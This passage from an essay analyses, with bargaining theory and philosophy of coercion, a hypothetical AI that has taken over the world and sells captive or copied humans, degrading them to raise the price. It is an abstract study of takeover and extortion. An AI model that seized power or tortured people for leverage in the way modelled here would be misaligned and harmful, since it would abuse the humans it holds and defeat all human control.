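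Zimmerman's account also makes it easier to explain the case of the alien collector, who enjoys owning humans but dislikes seeing them suffer. The moral baseline was hard to apply to him because he did not want the captives to be free. But the alternative Zimmerman requires doesn't have to be morally ideal. The collector would prefer to find the captives unharmed and on sale for 5, and the AI is preventing that, so it is coercing him too.

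Zimmerman's account is less good at separating degraded captives from unharmed ones. An AI that captured free people and now sells them unharmed is also preventing something the buyer would strongly prefer, which is that they go free without payment. Its offer is therefore coercive as well. Zimmerman does supply a way of measuring the difference. He holds that a proposal coerces only if complying is better than refusing by at least some threshold *n*:

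value of complying − value of refusing ≥ *n*

Paying for degraded captives leaves the buyer at 0 rather than −10, a difference of 10. Paying for unharmed captives leaves it at 5 rather than 0, a difference of 5. Degradation doubles the pressure, so if the threshold for coercion lay between 5 and 10, only the sale of degraded captives would be coercive. But Zimmerman doesn't think anyone can locate the threshold precisely. He is unsure what to say about a man who threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless he gets $199.

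Zimmerman was also unsure whether coercion requires the proposer to intend to make the recipient vulnerable. One prosecutor charges a suspect with trafficking heroin because she has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to scare the suspect into a bargain. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the second prosecutor coerces. An AI that hurts its captives to raise their price resembles the second prosecutor. If it had hurt them in an experiment and only later thought of selling them, it would resemble the first, and requiring this intention would clear it of coercion even though the captives had suffered just as much. That seems a good reason not to require the intention in every case.

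Some of this may be only a change of terms. Zimmerman concedes the word "offer" partly "for the sake of theoretical uniformity", and his preferred alternative serves much the same purpose as the moral baseline. He chooses it by what is feasible and who is blocking it, which are often easier to establish than rights. But sometimes rights seem to be what matters. An editor asked him to compare two cases. In one, a thief steals a car and offers to return it if the owner does an unpleasant job. In the other, an owner takes his car back from a thief and then makes the thief the same offer. The owner blocks the thief's preferred alternative just as effectively, yet many people would say that he coerces nobody. Zimmerman admitted that he didn't know whether this was coercion. The captives' case doesn't depend on the answer, because the AI isn't taking back its own property.

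Joel Feinberg at first required a coercer to have helped create or maintain the victim's predicament, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, he later seems to have relaxed this requirement. He allowed that a rich man who propositions a woman in desperate need of money may be coercing her even if he had nothing to do with her poverty. On that looser standard, the second factory owner may coerce the worker too. The AI is coercive on either standard because it caused the captives' suffering, so "coercive offer" describes its proposal better than "threat" or "offer" alone.

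### Anderson on the captor's power

Scott Anderson thinks philosophers have spent too long on baselines. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), he argues that the question of where to set a baseline arises only because most philosophers since Nozick have described coercion by its effect on the target's costs and benefits, so they need some earlier state to compare these with. He says they pay little attention to what the coercer is threatening to do or how it gained the power to do it.

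He prefers an older approach that defines coercion as using power to stop people from acting, whether by force, confinement or the threat of either. Locking someone up is a central case on this approach, though Nozick left it out of his definition. Rivera agrees that it should be included, because confinement shapes a prisoner's choices as much as any threat does. A prisoner obeys the guards because she depends on them for food and can't leave, and their threats would matter much less if she could.

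On Anderson's approach, we can say that the AI coerces its captives before it proposes anything to anyone. He shows why history matters with the example of a person trapped in a deep hole. A passer-by who finds him there has great power over him and may abuse it, but it is much more serious if someone dug the hole and pushed him in. The AI is like the person who dug the hole because it created its captives' predicament, and we can see this without a baseline.

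Anderson also complains that baseline accounts treat the coercer like a natural disaster, which sets the terms of a choice and then disappears. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he points out that coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses, and can change their demands or worsen their threats. Giving in may also strengthen them for next time. This is a strong objection to calling the AI's proposal an offer. If the buyer hesitates at a price of 10, the AI can make the captives' conditions worse, so that a refusal leaves the buyer at −20 instead of −10. Equal division then puts the price at 15. Measured from the captives' new condition, the new proposal is also an offer, and so would be the next. The buyer could receive a series of offers, each an improvement on the current situation, while the captives' treatment steadily got worse.

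It is less clear what Anderson's approach implies about the buyer. The AI can disable its captives completely, but it may have no power to disable a civilisation in another galaxy. Anderson anticipates the worry that his account leaves out kidnapping, blackmail and extortion, where a threat may damage the target's interests without affecting its ability to act. For blackmail, he distinguishes victims who are hiding their own bad behaviour from victims who are vulnerable through no fault of their own, such as someone whose ancestry would endanger him if it became known. Victims of the second kind are closer to his central cases. The buyer is also not to blame for its weakness, since caring about captives is not wrong. But the blackmail victim risks losing his safety or his place in society, while the buyer would remain as safe and free as ever.

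The captor's power alone cannot explain what degradation adds, because the AI has complete control over its captives and caused their predicament whether or not it hurts them. To say that degradation costs the buyer 5, we have to compare the price of 10 with what the buyer would have paid for unharmed captives, which requires a baseline.

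## The view that it depends on what the AI would do if nobody paid

Supporters of a third view use a no-payment baseline, which is what the AI would have done if it had known that nobody would ever pay. If it would not have hurt the captives, it is hurting them only because somebody might pay. If it would have hurt them anyway, refusing to pay protects nobody, and the chance to pay is an improvement.

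### The refusal test

Another way to state the view is that a proposal is a threat if the target does better by being known to refuse proposals of that kind. It is a trade, and therefore an offer, if the target does better by being known to accept them.

If every racketeer in town knows that the café owner will never pay, none of them has anything to gain by breaking her windows, so her reputation protects her. But if every glazier knows that she never pays for repairs, none of them will come, and her window stays cracked. The test also correctly classifies the proposal of a glazier who cracked the window himself the night before as a threat, because he would not have bothered if she were known never to hire glaziers.

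The test applies to a policy and not to a single choice. Once the AI has degraded its captives, the buyer does better to pay. A reputation for refusing helps only because the AI decided how to treat the captives earlier, with the buyer's likely response in mind. (Whether a real buyer could acquire that reputation and live up to it is a separate question.)

The payoffs at the time of the sale can't settle whether the AI is making a threat or an offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since in both cases two parties negotiate a payment that leaves each better off than if the talks fail. Suppose the captives have a painful disease that the AI did not cause but can cure, and that it troubles the buyer as much as degradation would. The buyer's gain and the price are then the same as for degraded captives.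 The difference is that the disease would have occurred whatever reputation the buyer had.

Contributors to LessWrong, the forum where Matolcsi posted his scheme, worked towards this test while arguing about the advice never to give in to blackmail, which one can follow only by knowing what counts as blackmail. One early answer was that a blackmailer makes you choose between two options that are both worse than the default, which is what would happen if he did nothing. But a man who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond also seems to be extorting money, even though he would do nothing if he weren't paid.

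Others replaced the default with a prediction of what the proposer would have done if he had not thought a deal was possible. On this version, social norms matter mainly as evidence of what he would have done. Most people would rescue the child without expecting money, so a man who asks for $1,000 is probably making a threat. If he would have walked on, he is making an offer to sell a rescue.

Soares used a version with two conditions in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He calls a proposal a "technical-threat" if the proposer would have no reason to make it to someone who was the sort to refuse, and if the recipient would have been better off without it. Both conditions are needed. Almost every sale meets the first, since a baker has no reason to offer bread to someone who never buys any, but sales usually fail the second because customers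 are better off for the offer. If a tyrant sends menacing demands because he enjoys it, his demands meet the second condition but not the first. He would send them even to people who never paid, so a reputation for refusing would not protect anyone from him.

The second condition shows that Soares was, after all, comparing Matolcsi's scheme with a world in which humans never proposed it. Matolcsi makes much the same comparison, but he and Soares have different AIs in mind. Soares seems to mean an AI that cares how its average copy fares. It might prefer being alone with a whole universe to having a million extra copies with ten planets each, even if every copy were glad to exist. Matolcsi answered that he was dealing with AIs that want something like paperclips, and that he never threatened to destroy any paperclips. Such an AI gains from the extra planets.

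### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

Lawyers have a similar problem, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that one side obtained by threatening to do something legal. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, argues that such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person would not have done the threatened act if making the threat had been impossible. If the person would have done it anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning.

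Suppose a supplier tells a customer that he won't deliver at the agreed price. If his costs have risen so much that he would rather break the contract, he is giving a warning. Forbidding the warning would not get the customer her goods, and it would prevent them from agreeing on a new price. If he would have delivered as agreed but hopes to squeeze her for more, the threat is contrived, and she is better off if the law stops him from gaining by it.

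Elhauge applies the same test to a 2012 decision of the US Supreme Court. Congress wanted the states to expand Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and threatened to withdraw existing Medicaid funds from any state that refused. The Court struck down the threat. Elhauge considers the threat contrived because Congress would not have ended the existing programme if it could not have used the programme as leverage.

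He designed the test for acts that are otherwise lawful, and torture is not one of them. He finds a threat to do something illegal easy to condemn. But there may be no court with power over an AI that has taken over the world, and his distinction still helps a buyer decide how to respond.

A contrived threat can still be credible. Its credibility depends on what the threatener would do after a refusal, but whether it is contrived depends on what would have happened if no threat had been possible. An AI that has already worsened its captives' conditions loses nothing more by leaving them that way, so the buyer should believe that it will, even though the threat is contrived.

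The AI also cannot escape the test by committing itself in advance. Suppose it builds a device that will automatically hurt any captives who remain unsold after a certain date, and only then contacts the buyer. The device will hurt unsold captives whether or not the AI says anything. According to Elhauge, this could count as a warning under the definition used by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, because Schelling considers the threatener's interests just before it makes the threat. Elhauge looks further back and asks whether the AI would have built the device if it could not have made the threat. He treats anger the same way, as contrived when people work themselves into a rage to make their threats believable. An AI that could alter its own preferences might do this much more easily.

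Going back further also covers the case of an AI that mistreats its captives for a century before looking for a buyer. The AI would not have mistreated them without the prospect of a sale, so it is making a threat, however normal their suffering has become.

The refusal test and Elhauge's test usually agree, but they can differ if the AI says nothing. Suppose it degrades its captives, leaves them where a rich civilisation is bound to find them, and waits for the finders to propose a price. It would do the same if it had no means of making a threat, so on Elhauge's wording the suffering is uncontrived. But it would not do so if nobody ever paid, so the refusal test's no-payment baseline suits the captives' case better.

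### What three buyers would get

In the example, an AI that expects no payment loses 1 by storing its captives and 2 by degrading them. If we assume that deleting them costs nothing, it deletes them. (An AI that stored captives and then failed to sell them might leave them where they were, because it would already have paid for the storage. One that knew from the start that nobody would buy would never have stored them.)

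The table compares three buyers with different reputations. The AI still gets half the gain unless the buyer is known to refuse that price.

| The buyer is known to | What the AI does | Price | AI's profit | Buyer's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay any price | Degrades the captives and sells them | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Pay 5 at most | Sells them unharmed | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pay nothing | Deletes them | None | 0 | −5 |

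In the second row, the AI could still degrade the captives and sell them for 5, but after costs of 2 it would make only 3, so it leaves them unharmed.

A buyer who pays any price does worse by 5 than one who refuses only the raised price, so worsening the captives' conditions is a threat. A buyer who pays nothing does worse by 10 than one who pays up to 5, so preserving the captives for sale is a trade.

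This view gives a reason to treat imprisonment and degradation differently, which the moral baseline and Frankfurt's test could not do. The AI does both for money. If nobody paid for captives, these people would be dead, so the buyer prefers that they be held for sale. But the buyer would rather they not be degraded, and they would be unharmed if nobody paid extra for degraded captives.

### When the AI sells both together

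The AI has no reason to present the two parts separately, so it will make a single proposal that the buyer pay 10 and the suffering captives go free. A buyer who considers only whether to be known for accepting or refusing such proposals compares the first row of the table with the last. Accepting leaves the buyer at 0 and refusing leaves it at −5, so the package passes as an offer. It also passes Soares's test, because a buyer who pays is better off than if the AI had never started selling captives.

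Ordinary companies can also worsen conditions to get people to pay more. Nineteenth-century railways reportedly fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. The passengers were still better off with the railway than without it, so the service as a whole was a trade. But if nobody had been willing to pay to avoid the benches, the railways would have had no reason to make them so uncomfortable.

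The package fails the test if the AI demands too much. If the AI takes a share *s* of the buyer's gain of 20, the price is 20*s* and the buyer ends up at 10 − 20*s*. A buyer known to refuse everything ends up at −5, so the package is a threat when

10 − 20*s* < −5, that is, when *s* > 3/4.

When the AI's share is exactly three quarters, the price is 15, which is how much more the buyer values the captives' release than their deletion. Above that price, the buyer would have done better to be known for never buying captives. The AI can also reach 15 with an equal split, by worsening the captives' conditions until the buyer values them at −20. A buyer who judged the package only as a whole would therefore tolerate a great deal of cruelty, and an AI that knew this would have reason to be as cruel as the buyer would tolerate.

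The sale of unharmed captives never fails the test this way, because even if the AI took the buyer's entire gain of 10, the buyer would end up at 0, which is better than −5.

The package passes because it combines extortion with a deal that the buyer wants. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes an extortionist, who proposes to hurt you unless you give him something, from someone practising brinkmanship, who proposes to wreck a deal unless you give him better terms. According to the post, the two differ in the default point, which is what happens if nobody makes the threat. An AI that would delete unharmed captives sooner than sell them for less than 9 is practising brinkmanship, and a buyer who refuses all deals loses the captives. An AI that degrades them is practising extortion, but because it attaches the extortion to the sale, a buyer who refuses all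 deals still loses them.

### How finely to divide the AI's conduct

The obvious remedy is to judge each part of the demand separately. Elhauge does this for contracts, where a supplier may use a good reason for a small price increase to justify a much larger one. In one example, a supplier has agreed to make metal castings for 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, rivals charge 55 cents but would take several months to deliver, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75. Refusing to deliver for less than 55 could be a genuine warning, but the demand for the other 20 cents is contrived because the supplier would have delivered without it. Similarly, the AI can truthfully say that it would not have kept the captives for nothing, but this doesn't justify a price of 10 when it would have sold them unharmed for 5.

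But the AI would also have sold the captives for less than 5. Storage costs only 1, so a buyer known to pay no more than 2 could get unharmed captives for 2 and end up at 8. The price of 5 is therefore also a threat on the refusal test. By the same reasoning, the AI would do better to be known for refusing 5 and holding out for 9, so the buyer's bid of 5 is a threat to the AI. Anyone who haggles would be threatening the other side. Frankfurt's butcher would again be threatening his customers when he raised the price of sausages, if he would have kept selling at the old price to people who refused to pay more.

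Elhauge can avoid this because his supplier has signed a contract, which gives the customer a claim to the castings at 50 cents. The AI has no contract with anyone, so the verdict depends on how we divide up its conduct. If we judge everything it does together, torture for profit is an offer at any price up to 15, but if we judge each unit of the price separately, it is a threat whenever the AI makes any profit.

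One suggestion from the LessWrong discussions is to look for waste, because an extortionist spends resources on something whose only use is to improve his bargaining position. When the AI asks for 5 instead of 2, it moves 3 from the buyer to itself and destroys nothing. When it degrades the captives, the buyer loses 5 and the AI gains 4, so 1 is wasted. Elhauge also relies partly on waste to defend his test. If a change to a contract would benefit the parties overall, the side that wants it can offer the other a bonus and doesn't need a contrived threat.

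In the example, degradation is wasteful and hard bargaining is not, but only because degrading the captives costs the AI something. An AI might be able to degrade a stored mind by changing a single setting, at almost no cost. Degradation would then move 5 from the buyer to the AI, just as a higher price would. The captives' suffering is still an obvious loss, but counting it for its own sake gives weight to their interests, which the test was supposed to avoid.

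### What the test leaves out

If Nozick's slave were known to refuse every bargain, his owner would still beat him daily, so on this test the owner is making an offer. An AI that tortures its captives for pleasure likewise makes an offer when it proposes to stop for a payment, while an AI that tortures them for profit makes a threat. Many people would think the AI that tortures for pleasure is at least as bad as the one that tortures for profit.

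Elhauge regards this as a strength of his test. He points out that Nozick's moral baseline makes a difference only when the threatened act would have happened anyway. Forbidding the proposal in those cases prevents only the agreement that might have replaced the act, so there will be more immoral conduct. If the law punishes that conduct too lightly, he argues, it should increase the punishment.

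This view is persuasive as advice to a buyer. Refusing on principle to deal with a sadist would leave the captives suffering and gain nothing. But whether something is a threat also affects what people owe each other afterwards. Garnett's corrupt pharmacist is making a threat if he would have given the medicine to customers known never to pay, and an offer if he would have sent them away. Either way, the customer who paid seems entitled to his money back. The no-payment baseline helps the buyer decide which reputation to want, but it isn't enough to settle whether it would be wrong to take the planets back once the captives were safe.

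The captives' suffering also matters under this test only as much as it matters to the buyer. In the example, a buyer who pays 10 for degraded captives ends up at 0 because the buyer gives no weight to their past suffering once they are free. Suppose instead that the buyer regards that suffering as a loss of *x* that rescue cannot cancel. The price stays at 10, because the loss is the same with or without a deal, but the buyer ends up at −*x*. If *x* is more than 5, the buyer would have done better to be known for refusing everything, and the package is a threat even with an equal split.

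On these assumptions, a century of torture before the sale makes the package more likely to count as a threat, but only if the buyer cares about suffering that is already over. If the buyer cares only about the captives' condition on arrival, the century of torture makes no difference. On the expected baseline, the torture made the package less likely to count as a threat.

### What the AI would really have done

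The no-payment baseline is hypothetical and can be imagined in more than one way. One LessWrong contributor proposed asking how the other side would act towards someone who could not respond to incentives. Another objected that this does not describe any definite person, because someone who ignores incentives must still do something, and might hand out $1,000 to strangers for no reason.

The result also depends on how many buyers we imagine refusing. Suppose two civilisations care about the captives and only one is known never to pay. The AI sells to the other, the captives go free, and the civilisation that refused ends up at 10 without paying anything. If we consider only that civilisation's reputation, even the sale of unharmed captives counts as a threat, which is odd because the captives would be dead without the sale. We can avoid this result by imagining that nobody pays, but then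 a single buyer can no longer use the test to work out which reputation would serve it best.

Even if we agree on what to imagine, the answer depends on the AI's motives, which the buyer can't see. The example assumes that an unpaid AI would delete its captives. But Greenblatt thinks an AI might well care about humans a little, in which case it might keep them unharmed without being paid. The table shows how much the AI could charge for the package under different assumptions before the proposal became a threat.

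| What the AI would do if nobody paid | Buyer's position | The package is a threat if the price is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt the captives anyway | −10 | 20 |
| Delete them | −5 | 15 |
| Keep them unharmed | 0 | 10 |
| Set them free | 10 | 0 |

At the price of 10, the package is an offer in the first two rows and a threat in the last. In the third row, it leaves the buyer neither better nor worse off. A kinder AI is therefore more likely than a cruel one charging the same price to be making a threat, because the buyer had more to lose by being known to pay.

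The AI also has a reason to lie, since it wants the buyer to believe that the captives would have fared terribly if nobody had been willing to pay. Courts have a similar difficulty with people who claim that they would have broken a contract out of anger. Anger is easy to fake, and Elhauge thinks this is why contract law generally requires an objective reason for the threatened act, or some concrete benefit from it. He accepts that the rule will sometimes penalise a person who really was that angry.

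A buyer could adopt the same rule and presume that suffering is contrived unless the AI can show some other use for it. This gives the right answer in the example, since the AI pays to degrade its captives and gets only a higher price in return. The rule would give the wrong answer for an AI that enjoyed cruelty. The buyer would refuse a payment that would have freed the captives, and the refusal could not deter anything. The rule would also be harder to apply than it is in court. A judge who doubts a supplier's claim about the cost of metal can check what other suppliers charge, but the buyer may never have dealt with another AI that held captives.

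## How a baseline can be set when no default exists

All of these views require a baseline to compare the AI's proposal with. Habit or law usually provides one, but if an AI has overthrown every human institution, there is no contract to consult, and its captives may have no normal state of affairs to return to.

The choice of baseline affects the price as well as whether the proposal counts as a threat or an offer. In the example, the two sides split the buyer's gain equally, so the price is 5 if unsold captives stay in storage unharmed, 7.5 if the AI deletes them, and 10 if it leaves them degraded. An arbitrator could also use the same formula to set a price from a reference point other than what would actually happen without a sale.

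| Reference point | Buyer's position there | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the takeover | 10 | 0 |
| Unharmed storage | 0 | 5 |
| Deletion | −5 | 7.5 |
| Degradation | −10 | 10 |

Life before the takeover seems the fairest baseline, since the AI had no right to take it away. But an AI that expected a price of 0 would not keep anyone, because it would not recover the 1 unit it spends on storage.

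### Four cases without a default

Suppose an AI would have deleted its captives if it had not thought of selling them. It keeps them unharmed and says it will delete them unless the buyer pays. As before, this is a threat if the baseline is storage and an offer if the baseline is deletion, which is also the no-payment baseline. The captives are in storage when the talks begin, which is a reason to use storage as the baseline, but they are there only because of the planned sale. If storage is the baseline, an AI that deletes everyone on the first day never threatens anybody, while one that keeps them alive for a year while it looks for a buyer does. If deletion is the baseline, the AI gets credit for delaying a killing it had no right to commit. In the example, this credit is worth 2.5 to the AI, the difference between a price of 7.5 and a price of 5.

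An AI that can copy minds could make a thousand copies of one stored person solely to sell them, without capturing anyone else. The copies may remember a life before the takeover, but that life was the original's, and they would never have existed without the prospect of a sale. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never having existed, since if they had never existed, there would be nobody to be worse off. The buyer can avoid this question by asking which outcome it prefers itself.

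Let *m* be the value to the buyer of a world in which nobody made the copies. A buyer who welcomes extra happy people might put *m* at 0, well below the 10 it assigns to copies that exist and go free. A buyer who sees no benefit in extra people, but cannot bear to leave any of them captive, would put *m* at 10, because freeing the copies only returns it to where it would have been. After paying a price *p*, the buyer is at 10 − *p*, so the AI's business has made it worse off if

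*p* > 10 − *m*.

If *m* is 0, the buyer breaks even at a price of 10. If *m* is 10, the buyer loses by paying anything, even for copies that the AI has treated well. For that buyer, making people to sell them is already extortion, and treating them badly only raises the price.

The AI might also keep living humans in dark, narrow cells simply because light and space take more resources. This is not degradation in the sense used here, because the AI has not worsened their conditions to raise the price, but if they suffer as much as degraded captives, the price is still 10. If the AI would have kept these people anyway, say for experiments, it would have kept them in the same cells, and its proposal is an offer on the no-payment baseline. If it would otherwise have deleted them, a buyer who refuses is 5 below that baseline.

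The difficulty is that an AI with no concern for its captives will make them miserable if doing so saves anything. An AI that saved a millionth of a planet by turning off the lights could truthfully say it would have done so without a ransom. A contributor to a LessWrong thread on the concept of blackmail suggested that people dislike such conduct because of a folk norm that you ought to make someone better off if it takes no effort. That norm would make unharmed storage the baseline when comfort costs almost nothing, but not when it is expensive. If decent conditions cost the AI 3 more, a buyer who paid the 3 would be buying a real benefit, much as a prisoner's family might pay for his food. It is unclear how cheap comfort has to be before the AI owes it.

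The fourth case, from the same thread, is an AI facing buyers who refuse threats but accept offers. On the no-payment baseline, a sadist's proposal to stop hurting captives in return for payment counts as an offer, so the AI has a reason to make itself sadistic.

The table counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it leaves the buyer below the baseline. A buyer who pays may still end up above the baseline, because the AI can attach a threat to a sale that is worth making. The table also assumes that the buyer would rather the copies had never existed than have them suffer.

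| Case | Buyer after refusing | Life before the takeover | Unharmed storage | Deletion | Never made | No-payment baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captives who would otherwise have been deleted | −5 | Threat | Threat | Offer | Does not apply | Offer |
| Copies made to be sold | −10 | Does not apply | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Captives whose cheapest upkeep is miserable | −10 | Threat | Threat | Threat | Does not apply | Threat if the AI would have deleted them, offer if it would have kept them |
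| Captives of an AI that made itself cruel | −10 | Threat | Threat | Threat | Does not apply | Offer, unless we go back to before the change |

In the three cases where refusal leaves people suffering, the proposal is a threat under every baseline, except the no-payment baseline when the AI would have hurt them anyway. We can therefore often classify a proposal without knowing which baseline is right. The price is harder to settle because it depends on how far below the baseline the buyer is.

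### When each side chooses its own threat

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s. The mathematician John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier bargaining theory to cases where threats matter. In his model, each side first chooses what it will do if they don't agree. Together, these choices determine what each side gets without a deal, and the sides then bargain over what they can gain by agreeing.

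When the two sides can pay each other, each does best by choosing the threat that makes its own fallback payoff as high as possible relative to the other's. Suppose the AI has already paid for storage and will pay the extra 1 for degradation only if talks fail. Releasing the captives is worth 10 in total, so

price = (10 + AI's fallback − buyer's fallback) / 2

If the AI would leave unsold captives unharmed, the price is 5. If it would delete them, the price is (10 + 0 + 5)/2 = 7.5. If it would degrade them, the price is (10 − 1 + 10)/2 = 9.5, so the AI chooses to degrade them. The price is 9.5 rather than 10 because the AI would also lose 1 if the negotiation failed.

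After paying for storage, the AI makes 8.5, which is more than the 8 it made by hurting the captives before the talks. Nobody suffers as long as the talks succeed. An AI that could bind itself to a threat would therefore have no reason to hurt its captives in advance.

But Nash's result requires both sides to be bound by their threats. Once talks have failed, carrying out the threat costs the AI 1 and gains it nothing, so the buyer might reasonably doubt that it would do so. According to *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal repeatedly and can make contracts. An AI that expects to make a single sale and cannot bind itself is in a weaker position, so it has a reason to worsen its captives' conditions before the talks, because it can then leave them as they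 are at no further cost.

The buyer can choose a threat as well. Suppose it threatens to destroy 6 of the AI's planets if bargaining fails, at a loss of 1 to itself. The AI's fallback goes from −1 to −7 and the buyer's from −10 to −11, so the price drops to (10 − 7 + 11)/2 = 7. The buyer pays 2.5 less, but a breakdown would now be worse for both sides and no better for the captives.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) reaches the same solution by dividing the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players share equally the most they could earn together. In the competitive part, they fight over the difference between their payoffs. Each player's results from the two parts add up to their "coco value", short for cooperative-competitive. In the paper's example, the players can earn 680 together, 600 for one and 80 for the other. If each tried only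 to beat the other, they would get 300 and 100. The coco value keeps that gap of 200 and divides the rest equally, so they get 440 and 240.

In a later article, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), Kalai and Kalai report that all the major solutions with variable threats give the same result when two fully informed players can pay each other. An arbitrator who thought 9.5 was too much to pay a torturer therefore could not reduce it by choosing another of these solutions.

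Nash's model explains the AI's price but doesn't supply a baseline. A player chooses every fallback in the model, including storing the captives unharmed, so none is a default. In Esteban and Sákovics's *Endogenous bargaining power*, the agreement also depends on what would follow a disagreement, specifically how an open conflict between the two sides would be resolved. A buyer in another galaxy can't fight over the captives' conditions, so this model also gives the AI whatever advantage it can get from hurting them.

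### Removing the gains from harm

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the starting point of a bargain should exclude such advantages. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from the agreements that rational people would make and keep. His proviso forbids people to improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without them, and gains made this way don't count when bargaining begins. In his example, masters and slaves could both benefit if the slaves agreed to serve willingly and the masters stopped spending money on coercion. But once the coercion stopped, the former slaves would have no reason to keep the agreement, because only the coercion had made it worth accepting.

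The proviso removes the AI's gain from worsening the captives' conditions, so the price falls from 10 to 5. It may also remove the gain from capturing them, depending on whether humans would have kept control of Earth without the AI, the same uncertainty that affects Frankfurt's test. If it does, the price falls to 0 and the AI has no reason to keep anyone. Copies made to be sold would never have existed without the AI, so the verdict for them again depends on *m*.

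A more basic problem is that the captives may not be able to rely on the proviso at all. Gauthier's morality applies to people who can benefit one another by cooperating, and he accepted that it excludes those with nothing to contribute. The captives have nothing to trade. The buyer can complain that the AI has made the buyer worse off, but that complaint is only as strong as the buyer's concern for the captives.

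Game theorists have also tried to remove the reward for cruelty without relying on a theory of who has wronged whom. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the coco value encourages everyone to invent worse ways of hurting their opponents. If you acquire an option that you don't care about but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. The coco value depends on an axiom that a player never does worse by having more options, and Diffractor would drop that axiom. For example, in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. If she had a steering wheel, he would demand that she swerve some of the time.

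Diffractor suggests instead that the fallback should be an equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other is doing, without trying to improve its position in the talks. This rules out degradation, since hurting unsold captives costs the AI 1 and gains it nothing. We have to look at the AI's choices before it degrades anyone, however, because leaving degraded captives as they are costs it nothing. The equilibrium requirement also doesn't determine whether the AI stores or deletes unsold captives. If storage is already paid for, the AI is indifferent between the two, and the price could be anywhere from 5 to 7.5. If upkeep costs even a little each year, the AI deletes them and the price is 7.5. Diffractor acknowledges that there will usually be many such equilibria and no obvious way to pick one.

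Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It averages over the orders in which the players might move, with each player paying the others the least that will get them to cooperate. When one side can act and the other can only pay, the side that acts gets what it could have got by pleasing itself, plus a token amount, and the side that pays keeps the rest. Diffractor proves that in this setting no other division satisfies five conditions, one of which is that a side's power to hurt the other at no loss to itself makes no difference.

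An AI with no use for its captives can get a payoff of 0 by deleting them. Under the ROSE value, its ability to torture people earns it nothing. A buyer who reaches the AI before it has stored anyone pays 1 to cover the storage, plus a token amount, and ends up with a payoff of about 9.

One reader of Diffractor's proposal asked how an honest baker could make a living under it. If he has already baked a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away, his customer owes him one cent. To recover the cost of the ingredients, he would have to get her to agree to cover it before he baked. Similarly, an AI that stored people before finding a buyer would be owed almost nothing for them. Even with an agreement in advance, it would make almost no profit, so it would have little reason to keep humans.

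The ROSE value also depends on how we describe the game. If the AI can hand over the captives on its own, it gets only the token. If both sides must first agree on a price, the ROSE value is halfway between the lowest price the AI would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. In Diffractor's example, a widget worth $5 to its seller and $13 to its buyer sells for $9. Once storage is paid for, the AI's lowest price is 0, and the buyer's highest is 10, 15 or 20, depending on whether unsold captives are stored, deleted or degraded. The halfway prices are again 5, 7.5 and 10, so the AI gains as much from degrading the captives as it did before.

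Ray and Vohra (2024) suggest another way to limit the effect of threats. They study bargaining among many parties, some of whom could break away and form a coalition. In their solution, the final agreement has to satisfy these coalitions, but gains are not measured from what the coalitions threaten to do. If we treated the AI similarly, we could measure gains from unharmed storage and require only that it do at least as well by selling as by walking away. It gets nothing from hurting captives whom nobody buys, so its power to hurt them would leave the price at 5. But this assumes that unharmed storage is the right baseline.

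### Whether an agreed convention could serve

If no baseline is correct by nature, perhaps buyers and AIs could agree on one, as drivers agree on a side of the road. Another contributor to the LessWrong thread proposed that people complain of blackmail when there is an obvious point of agreement and someone threatens to push them below it. On this view, the baseline only needs to be the point that everyone expects everyone else to use. The contributor also mentioned firefighters' strikes, where expectations conflict and the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

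Unharmed storage is a promising baseline for stored minds. A mind that nobody is running has no experiences, so its condition is the same whichever AI holds it, and the parties don't have to debate how much comfort is enough. Living captives need food, space and company, so no baseline is equally obvious for them. A convention would have to specify decent conditions in detail, and an AI could look for cruelties it didn't cover.

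*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a reason self-interested agents might want such a convention. It suggests judging a practice by whether its existence helps or harms the average agent. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically extorts those who would otherwise have walked past, but most people accept it because they are better off in a society that has it.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it will be the AI or the buyer. Without a convention, the AI degrades the captives and makes 8 while the buyer ends up at 0, an average of 4. If everyone prices captives as though they were stored unharmed, the AI makes 4 and the buyer ends up at 5, an average of 4.5. The convention is better only because it avoids the 1 unit lost to degradation. Its advantage grows if some negotiations fail. If one in ten fails, the average is 3 without the convention and 4 with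 it, because a failed negotiation leaves the buyer at −10 without the convention and at 0 with it.

An AI that already holds captives knows it is the captor and not the target, so this argument may not persuade it. It might still accept the convention if another AI could threaten something it cares about. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also describes a decision theory on which an agent acts as it would have chosen to before learning its position. An AI following this theory might give up extortion even when it stood to profit, but we can't assume that an AI will follow it.

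The captives are not parties to the convention either. The calculation above includes their suffering only as far as the buyer cares about it, and traders who cared less might settle on a cheaper and crueller standard. Both sides can use a convention to predict the price, but we would still need a moral baseline to judge whether the convention was decent.

### Tracing an AI's cruelty to its cause

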